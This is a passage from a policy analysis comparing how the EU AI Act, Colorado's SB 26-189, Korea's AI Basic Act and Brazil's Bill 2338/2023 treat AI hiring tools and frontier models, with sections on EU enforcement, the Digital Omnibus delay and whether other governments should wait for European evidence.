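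The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a court challenge by xAI could delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The statute regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

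Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, considers this a higher bar than "substantial factor". Under the 2024 law, an output only had to be *capable* of altering the outcome. The new law is broader, though, in that it covers any technology that computes a score or recommendation from personal data, so a points formula with no AI in it could qualify.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, in the version the Senate approved in December 2024, also lists high-risk purposes, including screening and evaluating job candidates. Regulators could add to the list. The bill exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or serve as an intermediate step without influencing the decision.

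### A hiring tool under each law

Suppose a software vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's frontier model. An employer uses it to score 400 job applicants and passes the top 20 to a recruiter, who can look at the other 380 but rarely does.

In the EU, the hiring tool will be high-risk once the rules apply. The European Commission's draft includes almost the same example and classes the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking. The vendor, as provider, will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer, as deployer, will have to follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. The company that trained the model has duties for the model itself, and the tool's use in hiring does not add to them.

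Korea's Act probably covers the tool as well. Littler, another employment law firm, thinks the definition may include CV screening and candidate ranking. The vendor would then have to tell users in advance that the service relies on high-impact AI, manage its risks, be able to explain its results, provide for human intervention and keep records.

Whether the Korean employer has any duties is less clear. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the Act applies to businesses that develop and provide AI and to businesses that provide products or services incorporating it, and that neither group matches the EU's providers or deployers. An employer that buys a tool to choose its own staff arguably does not provide AI, or anything incorporating it, to anyone. It may therefore be a "user", whom the Act protects, while the applicants are not part of the transaction. A heading in *Challenges in Korea's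 AI Framework Act* (2026) describes the ministry's later rules on this subject as "tweaking who protects whom".

Colorado's new law clearly covers the tool, since its definition of material influence mentions both ranking and scoring. The vendor must give the employer documentation. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the tool's role in it, which means at least 380 explanations for one job. Rejected applicants can also ask the employer to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the tool's output.

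In an otherwise identical case, the tool only converts each CV to the same layout and files it in a searchable database, and the recruiter reads all 400.

| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 | The tool ranks applicants | The tool only reformats CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules for hiring apply from 2 December 2027 | High-risk: duties for vendor and employer | Exempt, but the vendor documents its reasons and registers the tool |
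| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force | Probably high-impact: duties for the vendor, doubtful for the employer | Probably not high-impact |
| Colorado: 2024 law | Repealed before it took effect | High-risk: duties for vendor and employer | Not high-risk |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Covered: the vendor documents, the employer informs and reviews | Not covered |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Bill, approved by the Senate in December 2024 | High-risk | Not high-risk |

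The tool's classification changes under all five texts, but only the EU's rules create a public record of the exempt tool. The frontier model's developer has the same obligations as before under the EU's model rules and California's SB 53, because the model has not changed.

A tool that *summarises* CVs is harder to classify than either version, and could well be high-risk in the EU but unregulated in Colorado. The language model must choose what to leave out, and an applicant may lose the job because of an omission. Colorado excludes tools used solely to summarise information for human review, though perhaps not if the summary contains an inference that influences the decision. The EU exception is narrower. Under the Commission's draft, a system that labels material as more or less useful does not meet the "narrow procedural task" condition, and a summariser does something close to that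 whenever it drops a paragraph.

### Lists, influence and who carries the duties

With a closed list, companies know in advance whether a law covers them, but the legislature has to think of every use that matters. The EU's list, for example, omits private housing, so a tool that ranks tenants for a private landlord is high-risk only if it also does something on the list, such as scoring their credit. Colorado's law covers decisions about home rentals directly.

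In other places the EU's list is broader than Colorado's. Both include employment, but the EU's also covers targeted job advertisements, on the reasoning that people cannot apply for a vacancy they never see, whereas Colorado excludes advertising. The EU's list also protects the self-employed. An app that ranks freelance plumbers for customers is high-risk in the Commission's view, but Colorado's employment category requires at least a possible employer-employee relationship.

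Korea's general test of significant impact could cover some uses that a list misses, but only within its listed areas, and a company may not know whether its use counts as high-risk until the ministry gives an opinion. A sensible compromise is a list that a regulator can extend, if it does so publicly and before the duties begin. The EU and Brazilian texts both work roughly this way.

All of these laws cover systems that assist a human decision-maker as well as systems that decide alone. Otherwise, an employer could avoid them by having someone approve every output. The laws differ in how they judge systems that assist. The EU looks at what the provider built the system to do, so its classification can be known before anyone uses it. Colorado looks at whether the output affected a particular decision. Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that ranks applicants, but says that she ignored the ranking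 and read every CV. In the EU the tool is still high-risk, but in Colorado the employer can argue that it owed the applicants no explanation. The employer also holds the evidence of what she did. Colorado's attorney general may write rules on material influence, including presumptions, and a presumption that a ranking influences the person who receives it would solve much of this problem.

The vendor of a hiring tool can correct a fault once for all its customers, but only the employer knows how its recruiters use the scores and which applicants they turned away. The EU places most duties on the vendor, as developer, while Colorado's new law places more of them on the employer, as deployer. The Colorado law limits the vendor's liability for discrimination to uses that the vendor intended or marketed. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.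 Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation, but applicants keep their rights under older discrimination laws.

An employer can also use a general chatbot to rank job applicants when the chatbot's provider has clearly ruled out that use. The EU Act can treat this as changing the system's intended purpose, which would make the employer the *provider* of a high-risk system, with the duties that a software vendor normally bears. In Colorado the same employer would most likely remain a deployer and have to send notices and respond to applicants, but the chatbot's provider would not have to give it any documentation. The EU's approach is harsher and probably deters more of this use, although a small firm may not realize that it has become a provider.

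### Why "frontier" and "high-risk" are independent

A company can put a small model to a high-risk use and a frontier model to a trivial one. All four combinations exist, as the EU's rules show:

| | The system ranks job applicants | The system suggests names for cats |
|---|---|---|
| Built on a frontier model | Heaviest model duties for the model's developer; high-risk duties for vendor and employer | Heaviest model duties for the model's developer only |
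| Built on a small model made for that one task | High-risk duties for vendor and employer only | Neither |

One statute can cover both frontier models and high-impact uses while keeping the two categories distinct, as Korea's does. Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, describes the Korean law as having a separate regulatory track for each.

If a legislature merged the categories of high-risk uses and frontier models by applying a compute threshold to hiring tools, it would exempt a small model that scores CVs. If it treated everything built on a frontier model as high-risk, an app that suggests cat names would need the same paperwork as a hiring tool. The app's maker could avoid the paperwork by switching to a weaker model, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

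Merging them also distorts the debate about whether regulation is working. Goodwin mentions a May 2026 agreement by EU bodies "to delay implementation of the EU's AI Act". That agreement mainly delayed the rules on high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule. Neither this delay nor Colorado's repeal was a retreat from frontier regulation, since Colorado's law was never about frontier models.

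The same confusion could do real damage in a federal law that overrides state laws. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers catastrophic risk from frontier models, so it should not affect Colorado's protection for job applicants. A clause that barred state laws on "advanced AI" without specifying the kind of rule might remove both that protection and state rules on catastrophic risk.

### What the model's developer should tell the others

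There is still a good case for connecting the two sets of rules, because the employer that has to explain a rejection did not build the tool, and the vendor that built it did not train the model. Colorado's law allows for the employer's dependence on the developer for information. The employer must give a rejected applicant the sources and categories of personal data that the tool used, but only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied the information.

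Employers also cannot detect some faults from their own hiring data. Suppose the frontier model shortlists 5 per cent of ordinary applicants but only 4 per cent of equally good ones who took a career break. If 100 of an employer's 400 applicants took a break, the model would shortlist about four of them instead of five. No employer could detect bias from a difference of one person. The model's developer could test 100,000 invented CVs of each kind and find that the model shortlisted about 5,000 without a career break and 4,000 with one. If hundreds of vendors build on that model, their products may all have the same fault, and a single warning from the developer would reach them all.

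Colorado requires part of this. A vendor must tell employers about the tool's intended and inappropriate uses, the categories of training data, known limitations and how to review its results, and must notify them of material updates. The duty usually doesn't apply to the company that supplies the vendor's underlying model. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for such decisions, and most frontier models are sold for general use. The EU does require providers of general-purpose models to inform the firms that build on those models about their capabilities and limitations.

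This duty has limits, because the model's developer cannot foresee every product, and a vendor can introduce bias through its own instructions to the model, which the developer never sees. The EU's rule also does not require the developer to test specifically for hiring bias, so the developer may have no findings to pass on. It would be reasonable to require the developer to disclose the weaknesses it has found and warn vendors when an update might change their results, but not to hold it responsible for each rejected applicant.

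A duty like this should not depend on whether the model is at the frontier, because a vendor needs the same information about a small model. The EU applies it at the lower level, to general-purpose models, so the provider of the small distilled model from the earlier test cases would have this duty too. But open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, so a vendor that builds its hiring tool on one has to find the faults itself.

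## What the first phase of the EU AI Act has shown

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring have not yet applied, because an amending law postponed them six days before most were due to start. The Act has therefore produced some evidence about regulating models, but its main lesson about regulating uses is that the rules are hard to get ready.

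### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify which tests to run or what to do about a bad result. Legislators left those details to the Code of Practice, which was due by 2 May 2025. According to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*, drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from developers, industry bodies, civil society and universities. Independent experts wrote successive drafts, and the participants commented on them. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began.

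The Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act*, written while the Code was being drafted, argues that the AI Office first proposed too closed a process, mostly involving developers, and then invited so many people that it was doubtful whether anyone could properly assess their views in the time available. The think tank also complained that academics rather than technical experts were in charge. That contrast is overstated, since the chairs included computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. It also worried that the Code might add requirements that are not in the Act, which Meta later gave as a reason for refusing to sign.

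The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a provider decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its models against those limits and reports the results to the AI Office.

### Who signed, and what signing gives them

The Commission published its first list of signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025. It had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In a later answer on its AI Act help site, the Commission says that most of the relevant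 providers of advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

A signatory can use its compliance with the Code to show that it complies with the Act, at least until formal European standards replace the Code. If the AI Office asks how a signatory tests whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, the company can show that it followed the Code's procedure. Meta has the same legal duties but must explain its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

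The Commission can still find that a signatory of the Code has broken the Act, although it must take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The main benefit of signing is predictability, which matters most to a company that would otherwise have to guess what the regulator wants.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The AI Office used the first twelve months for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from developers and discussed how they assess and reduce risk. It described these talks as its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August 2026, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue was not enough.

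Accounts differ on how well the AI Office's first requests for information worked. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, calls the office's approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an AI Office official who was less satisfied and said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information.

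The official's example was the summary of training data that every provider must publish. By August 2026 many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the missing summaries may be lawful, because models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the clearest result of the year without enforcement is that many companies did not write the summary properly while there was no penalty, even though it took little work and the Commission had supplied a template.

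### The AI Office's powers and staff

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, though news reports often mention only the percentage. A company with €300 million in turnover could be fined up to 5 per cent of it.

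| Power | Article of the Act | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | First requests in August; more to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and November |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | None announced |
| Require a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None announced |
| Fine a provider | 101 | None announced |

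Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. That is about two for each of the roughly eighteen models that CSIS counted above the EU's threshold. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, but its figure is not excessive, since 160 people would be fewer than one for every two models if the projection of 357 models above the threshold by 2030 is right.

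The office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The office has also opened a complaints tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and one for firms that build on someone else's model. These channels could help a small regulator considerably, because an engineer inside a company or a customer who never received the required documentation may know about a breach long before the office does.

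### The first requests for information

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began. The Commission has confirmed the week but not the day. Technology commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv, in an article published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

Reports differ on who received the requests and why. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had been asked about safety, security and how they train their models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says the requests went to dozens of companies in response to that summer's security incidents. According to Euractiv's more detailed interview, the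 Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, contacting those that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models were also asked about security. Most of the requests were therefore about overdue disclosures and replies, and would have made sense without any incident.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the security questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not get these questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

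The Commission's tone hardened in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. He also said that the Act was "fully enforced", but this was not true of the high-risk rules or of models already on sale before August 2025.

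The Commission has not published any of the answers. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had also replied to its later questions about their security incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

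A formal case would test the limits of the Act's research exemption, because both sets of incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If that argument failed, other regulators would learn that a law that applies when a model is put on the market can miss dangers that arise before release.

### Why the high-risk rules were not ready

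A provider of a high-risk system must make it accurate and secure to an "appropriate" level. For a hiring tool, someone has to turn "appropriate" into a test that specifies how to measure error and what limit the tool must meet. The EU relies on its standards bodies to do this, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, a provider can still comply, but it has to choose its own test, which the authority may not accept.

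The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025, a date the Centre for European Reform correctly called unrealistic at the time. The Commission was also late with its own guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which were due by 2 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed this deadline and then a revised one because officials needed more time to deal with comments. The Commission published a draft in May, less than three months before the rules were due to start.

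National governments were also behind schedule. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. In the other countries, a vendor with a question about its hiring tool might not have known whom to ask.

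### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators had hoped to agree in April 2026, but a dispute over products that already have their own safety laws delayed them, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

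The rules for listed uses such as hiring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in products such as lifts moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had first proposed that the rules start when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

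The Omnibus made several other changes:

- **A ninth ban.** Besides non-consensual intimate images, it covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to produce either, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.
- **Staff training.** Companies no longer have to *ensure* that their staff understand AI well enough. They have to take measures that support this.
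- **Testing for bias.** Companies that use high-risk systems, and providers of other systems and models, may now process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do this.
- **Smaller companies.** Some of the lighter requirements for small firms now also apply to somewhat larger ones.
- **Central supervision.** The AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. A developer's own chatbot is therefore a matter for Brussels, while a loan-scoring tool that another firm builds on the same model stays with a national authority.

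In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. They got a shorter pause that covered only high-risk uses.

### Arguments over the delay

In the recitals of the Omnibus, which set out its reasons, the European Union blames delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The argument is strongest for small vendors. If a vendor designed its own accuracy test in 2026 and the standard required a different one in 2027, it would have to pay for the work twice, and the applicants its tool ranked in the meantime might be no better protected.

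The main argument against the delay is that employers already use these tools. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects in early 2027 will lack the protections the Act originally promised for August 2026. In their joint opinion on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities were concerned about postponing the main high-risk rules and suggested keeping the original date for some, such as those on transparency. This was sensible, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses AI.

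The delay also affects which systems the rules will cover after they start. A high-risk system already on the market at that point is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool first sold in mid-2027 would have been covered under the old timetable, but under the new one it can stay outside the rules for as long as its vendor doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

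The delay was probably unavoidable for the parts that depend on standards, because so little was ready. Nobody has yet tried to apply the rules, so the delay does not show that they were unworkable. There are some signs of preparation. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental-rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. The consultation will close more than ten months before the duty begins, which is far better than the timing of the draft guidelines.

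### Costs, withheld products and safety practices

The best-known figures on compliance costs are forecasts from 2021. The Commission paid for the main study, in which Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS and two consultancies split each proposed requirement into tasks and estimated the time and wages for each. From this, the Commission expected that a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for checks, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the development cost in total. But the study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, so a small vendor whose only product cost €170,000 to develop would spend more on quality management than on the product.

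In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Its parent organisation receives money from large technology companies. Researchers at CEPS objected that this estimate applied a worst-case cost far too widely, since most AI systems are not high-risk and many companies already do some of the required work. Neither forecast can be checked until companies have to comply. Both are based on the 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so they do not cover what a frontier developer now spends on evaluations, security and reports to the AI Office.

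Some companies have withheld products from Europe, but the best-known cases predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for models took effect, and mostly concern other laws. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both images and text there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was then in dispute with privacy regulators over training data. The companies may also have been preparing for the AI Act, but their statements are weak evidence because each had an interest in looser rules. A better test would compare release dates in Europe and elsewhere before and after that date, and separate the effects of the AI Act from those of privacy and competition law.

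It is just as hard to show that the Act has made developers safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, before the Code existed. Since January 2026 California has also required large frontier developers to publish one, so a new framework may owe as much to California's law as to the EU's. The public also cannot see much of what the Code has added, because developers send their full reports to the AI Office and need to publish summaries only in some circumstances.

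The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project led from Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the year the EU's duties began. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, and the duties were only months old, so the fall does not show that the Act failed. It does contradict any claim that the Act quickly made the industry more open. A later edition that compared the same companies on the same indicators after a year or two of enforcement would be much better evidence of the Act's effect.

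### What another regulator can learn, and when

The dates in the last column are legal deadlines unless the entry says otherwise.

| Subject | What the record already shows | What it cannot show yet | When evidence is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing detailed rules with industry | The EU produced a usable Code in just over nine months, and most leading developers signed it | Whether signatories follow it | No fixed date; depends on what the Commission publishes |
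| Duties without penalties | Many developers neglected even the training-data summary | Whether the threat of fines changes this | As the Commission acts on the answers to its August requests; no fixed date |
| Enforcement against frontier developers | The Commission sent its first requests within about three weeks | Whether it can evaluate a model, win a case or collect a fine | Formal investigations possible in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg; no date for a decision |
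| Models already on sale before August 2025 | They got two extra years | Whether developers can document old models properly | From 2 August 2027 |
| Staffing | The evaluation unit started with 36 people | Whether that is enough | The Commission must evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028 |
| Technical standards for high-risk uses | They were not ready for the original date | Whether they will be ready for the new one | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
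| Cost of the high-risk rules | Forecasts only | What vendors and employers actually spend | After those same dates |
| Fewer accidents or fairer decisions | Nothing reliable | Whether the Act reduces harm | The Commission's first full review is due by 2 August 2029 |

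## Should other regulators wait for European evidence?

A government without a frontier AI law could let the EU go first and legislate once it has seen the results. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. European practice will soon show which rules work.
2. The lessons will apply elsewhere.
3. A bad law is hard to undo.
4. The harm in the meantime is small.

Each of the four premises is true of only some rules. If all four are true of a rule, a government that waits to adopt it loses little and avoids a mistake it would be stuck with.

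### How soon the evidence will come

Evidence on the Act's rules for models could come soon, since the Commission may open investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic by January. Those cases could show whether the Act's vague definition of a serious incident works in practice, and whether the AI Office's small evaluation unit can challenge a frontier developer's own account of its safety.

For rules on uses, by contrast, waiting for European evidence can take much longer than planned. Suppose a government decided in August 2025 to do nothing about hiring tools until the EU's rules had run for a year. It expected to wait 24 months, until August 2027. The Digital Omnibus then moved the start of those rules to December 2027, which extended the wait to 40 months, until December 2028. Even then, the government would learn mostly about new tools, because the rules generally exclude those already on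 the market unless their design changes significantly.

The delay arose partly because the AI Act had no comparable predecessor. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) contrast it with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR largely repeated the provisions of an older directive, so companies preparing for it could use existing tools and expertise. Lewis and colleagues argue that people should therefore treat the AI Act, for now, as a way of learning which technical and organisational measures work. They accept that legislating before those measures were mature may look premature, but think it gave everyone a concrete reason to develop them.

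If they are right, much of the evidence exists only because a government legislated before it had that evidence. A government that waits is relying on another to act first, and if every government waited, much of the evidence would never exist.

Other governments may also be unable to see the evidence that exists. The Commission has not published the companies' answers to its requests, and developers that follow the Code send their full reports only to the AI Office. To get these documents, a foreign regulator needs either an agreement with the EU or a domestic law that entitles it to them.

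### Whether the lessons apply elsewhere

The same few companies sell the same models almost everywhere, so if the AI Office finds a reliable way to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the test will work just as well in London or Ottawa. Lessons about drafting should also apply in other countries. Any legislature can see what happens when a law requires reports of "serious" incidents and leaves the word vague.

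Europe's experience with hiring tools will be less useful to other regulators. As Lewis and colleagues explain, the Act relies on the EU's product safety system to also protect fundamental rights, which it was not built to do. If the hiring rules work badly, the cause may be late standards or unprepared national authorities. Colorado's new law depends on neither, so a European failure would not show that Colorado's approach is wrong. Outside observers would struggle to tell whether the rules themselves or their implementation was at fault.

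Success in Europe could also mislead other regulators, because few of them can threaten a developer with the loss of a market of about 450 million people. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that most of the best models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A developer that answers EU regulators within weeks might take longer to answer a smaller country's regulator.

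### Whether a bad law is hard to undo

The best-known argument about timing is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could change it easily but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Social media is the usual modern example. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Harding warned that doing nothing about AI would lead to the same outcome as with social media, with a great deal of harm, no action, and then calls for a ban.

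The dilemma applies to laws as well as technologies. A new law rests partly on guesses, but it is easier to change because few people depend on it yet. After some years, it is harder to change because companies have hired compliance staff, consultants sell audits, and large firms may have come to like a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lord Young raised this last worry in the same debate.

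Recent experience is more encouraging. Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI two years after passing it. New York rewrote the RAISE Act in about three months, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. But all three legislatures acted before the rules applied to anyone, so these cases provide little evidence about removing a law already in operation.

They may also be better evidence about strict laws than about weak ones. Colorado dropped duties and the EU delayed them, both after pressure from business. A company notices when a rule is too expensive and complains, but an applicant whom a weak rule fails to protect may never learn that a program rejected her. Legislators can also tighten a law, as the Omnibus did by adding a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, but that harm was unusually visible.

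Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission and has since left, wanted the EU to halt implementation of part of the Act before it took hold and write a better law, if it needed one at all. In a September 2025 interview, reported in Erixon's *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, he said that legislators had rushed in the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. This criticism is only partly fair, since work on those rules had begun before ChatGPT.

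Erixon, who is also critical of the Act, replies that a pause delays a law without improving it. He also thinks a pause of a year or two would be too short to help Europe catch up in AI investment. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament quoted in *Potential EU AI Act pause opens new questions* (Duball, 2025), thought some delay acceptable but feared that a long one would make the Act lose momentum. In the end, the EU postponed the rules on uses and kept the model rules that Mazzini most disliked. If it had taken his advice, other governments would now have no European enforcement to learn from.

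Waiting has irreversible effects of its own. Once a developer releases a model's weights, no later law can recall the copies.

### How much harm happens in the meantime

The best argument for waiting is that a country without an AI law still has other laws that apply to AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made this case in February 2026 in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that equality and data protection law applies to AI as it does to any other statistical method, and that the AI Security Institute examines models before release. In the Lords debate, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen safeguards. A country that waits also benefits from other countries' laws. For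 example, if the EU's Code leads a developer to secure its model weights better, people in Britain are safer too.

Narayan weakened the case when an MP asked whether the government had analysed the gaps in existing regulation. He said he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole. Ministers had looked at particular harms and found, for example, that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, so they sought powers to bring them in. This approach can work quickly once somebody has noticed a harm, but a government that has not looked for other harms has no basis for calling them small. Lord Holmes, who opened the Lords debate, gave the example of young people who miss out on job interviews without knowing that AI rejected them.

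The business committee found that voluntary testing guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents, and that nobody has to act if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

On 27 November 2026 an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. Three days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attack had been "enabled using AI tools", according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

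These attacks show that the harm is real and growing, but not that a frontier AI law would have stopped them. A British duty to publish safety frameworks does not affect someone who attacks a department with an open-weight model trained abroad. Delaying a particular rule does harm only to the extent that the rule would have prevented it.

The harm from waiting is hardest to estimate for the gravest risks. The AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. Nobody can measure the chance of an enormous loss, yet even a small chance can outweigh everything else in the estimate.

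### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple formula brings these considerations together. Let H be the expected harm that a rule would prevent during the wait, p the chance that European evidence would show the rule to be wrong, and L the loss from having adopted a wrong rule. A government that legislates now faces an expected loss of p × L, and one that waits faces H. Waiting pays only if

pL > H.

Here p is the chance that the rule is wrong and that European evidence reveals the fault in time. People tend to set p too high by treating it as only the chance that the rule is wrong. If the rule has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, and European evidence has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a wrong rule in time, then p is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2.

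The following two cases use invented numbers and assume that a regulator plans to wait two years. In the first, a detailed testing rule for hiring tools would prevent £10 million of harm a year. In the second, a duty to report frontier AI incidents would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a £2 billion accident during the wait.

| Illustrative case | H | p | L | pL | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
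| Detailed testing rule for hiring tools | £20 million | 0.4 | £100 million | £40 million | Wait |
| Incident reporting for frontier models | £20 million | 0.2 | £30 million | £6 million | Legislate now |

The harm is the same in both cases, but a mistaken testing rule makes every vendor redesign its product, while a mistaken reporting rule mostly creates unnecessary paperwork.

The EU's postponement lengthens the wait in the hiring case from 24 months to 40 and raises H from £20 million to about £33 million, which is still less than £40 million. A second postponement of the same length would raise H to about £47 million, and the government would have done better to legislate at the start.

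A government that waits for European evidence might never notice when to stop, because past harm cannot be undone and only future harm counts in a new decision. Each time it decided, waiting another 16 months would cost about £13 million, while legislating would carry an expected loss of £40 million. The government would sensibly choose to wait each time and still end up worse off overall. A government that decides to wait should therefore set a final date in advance.

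### A law with a review date

A government can also pass a provisional law, which lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This lowers L, because a wrong rule does damage for less time.

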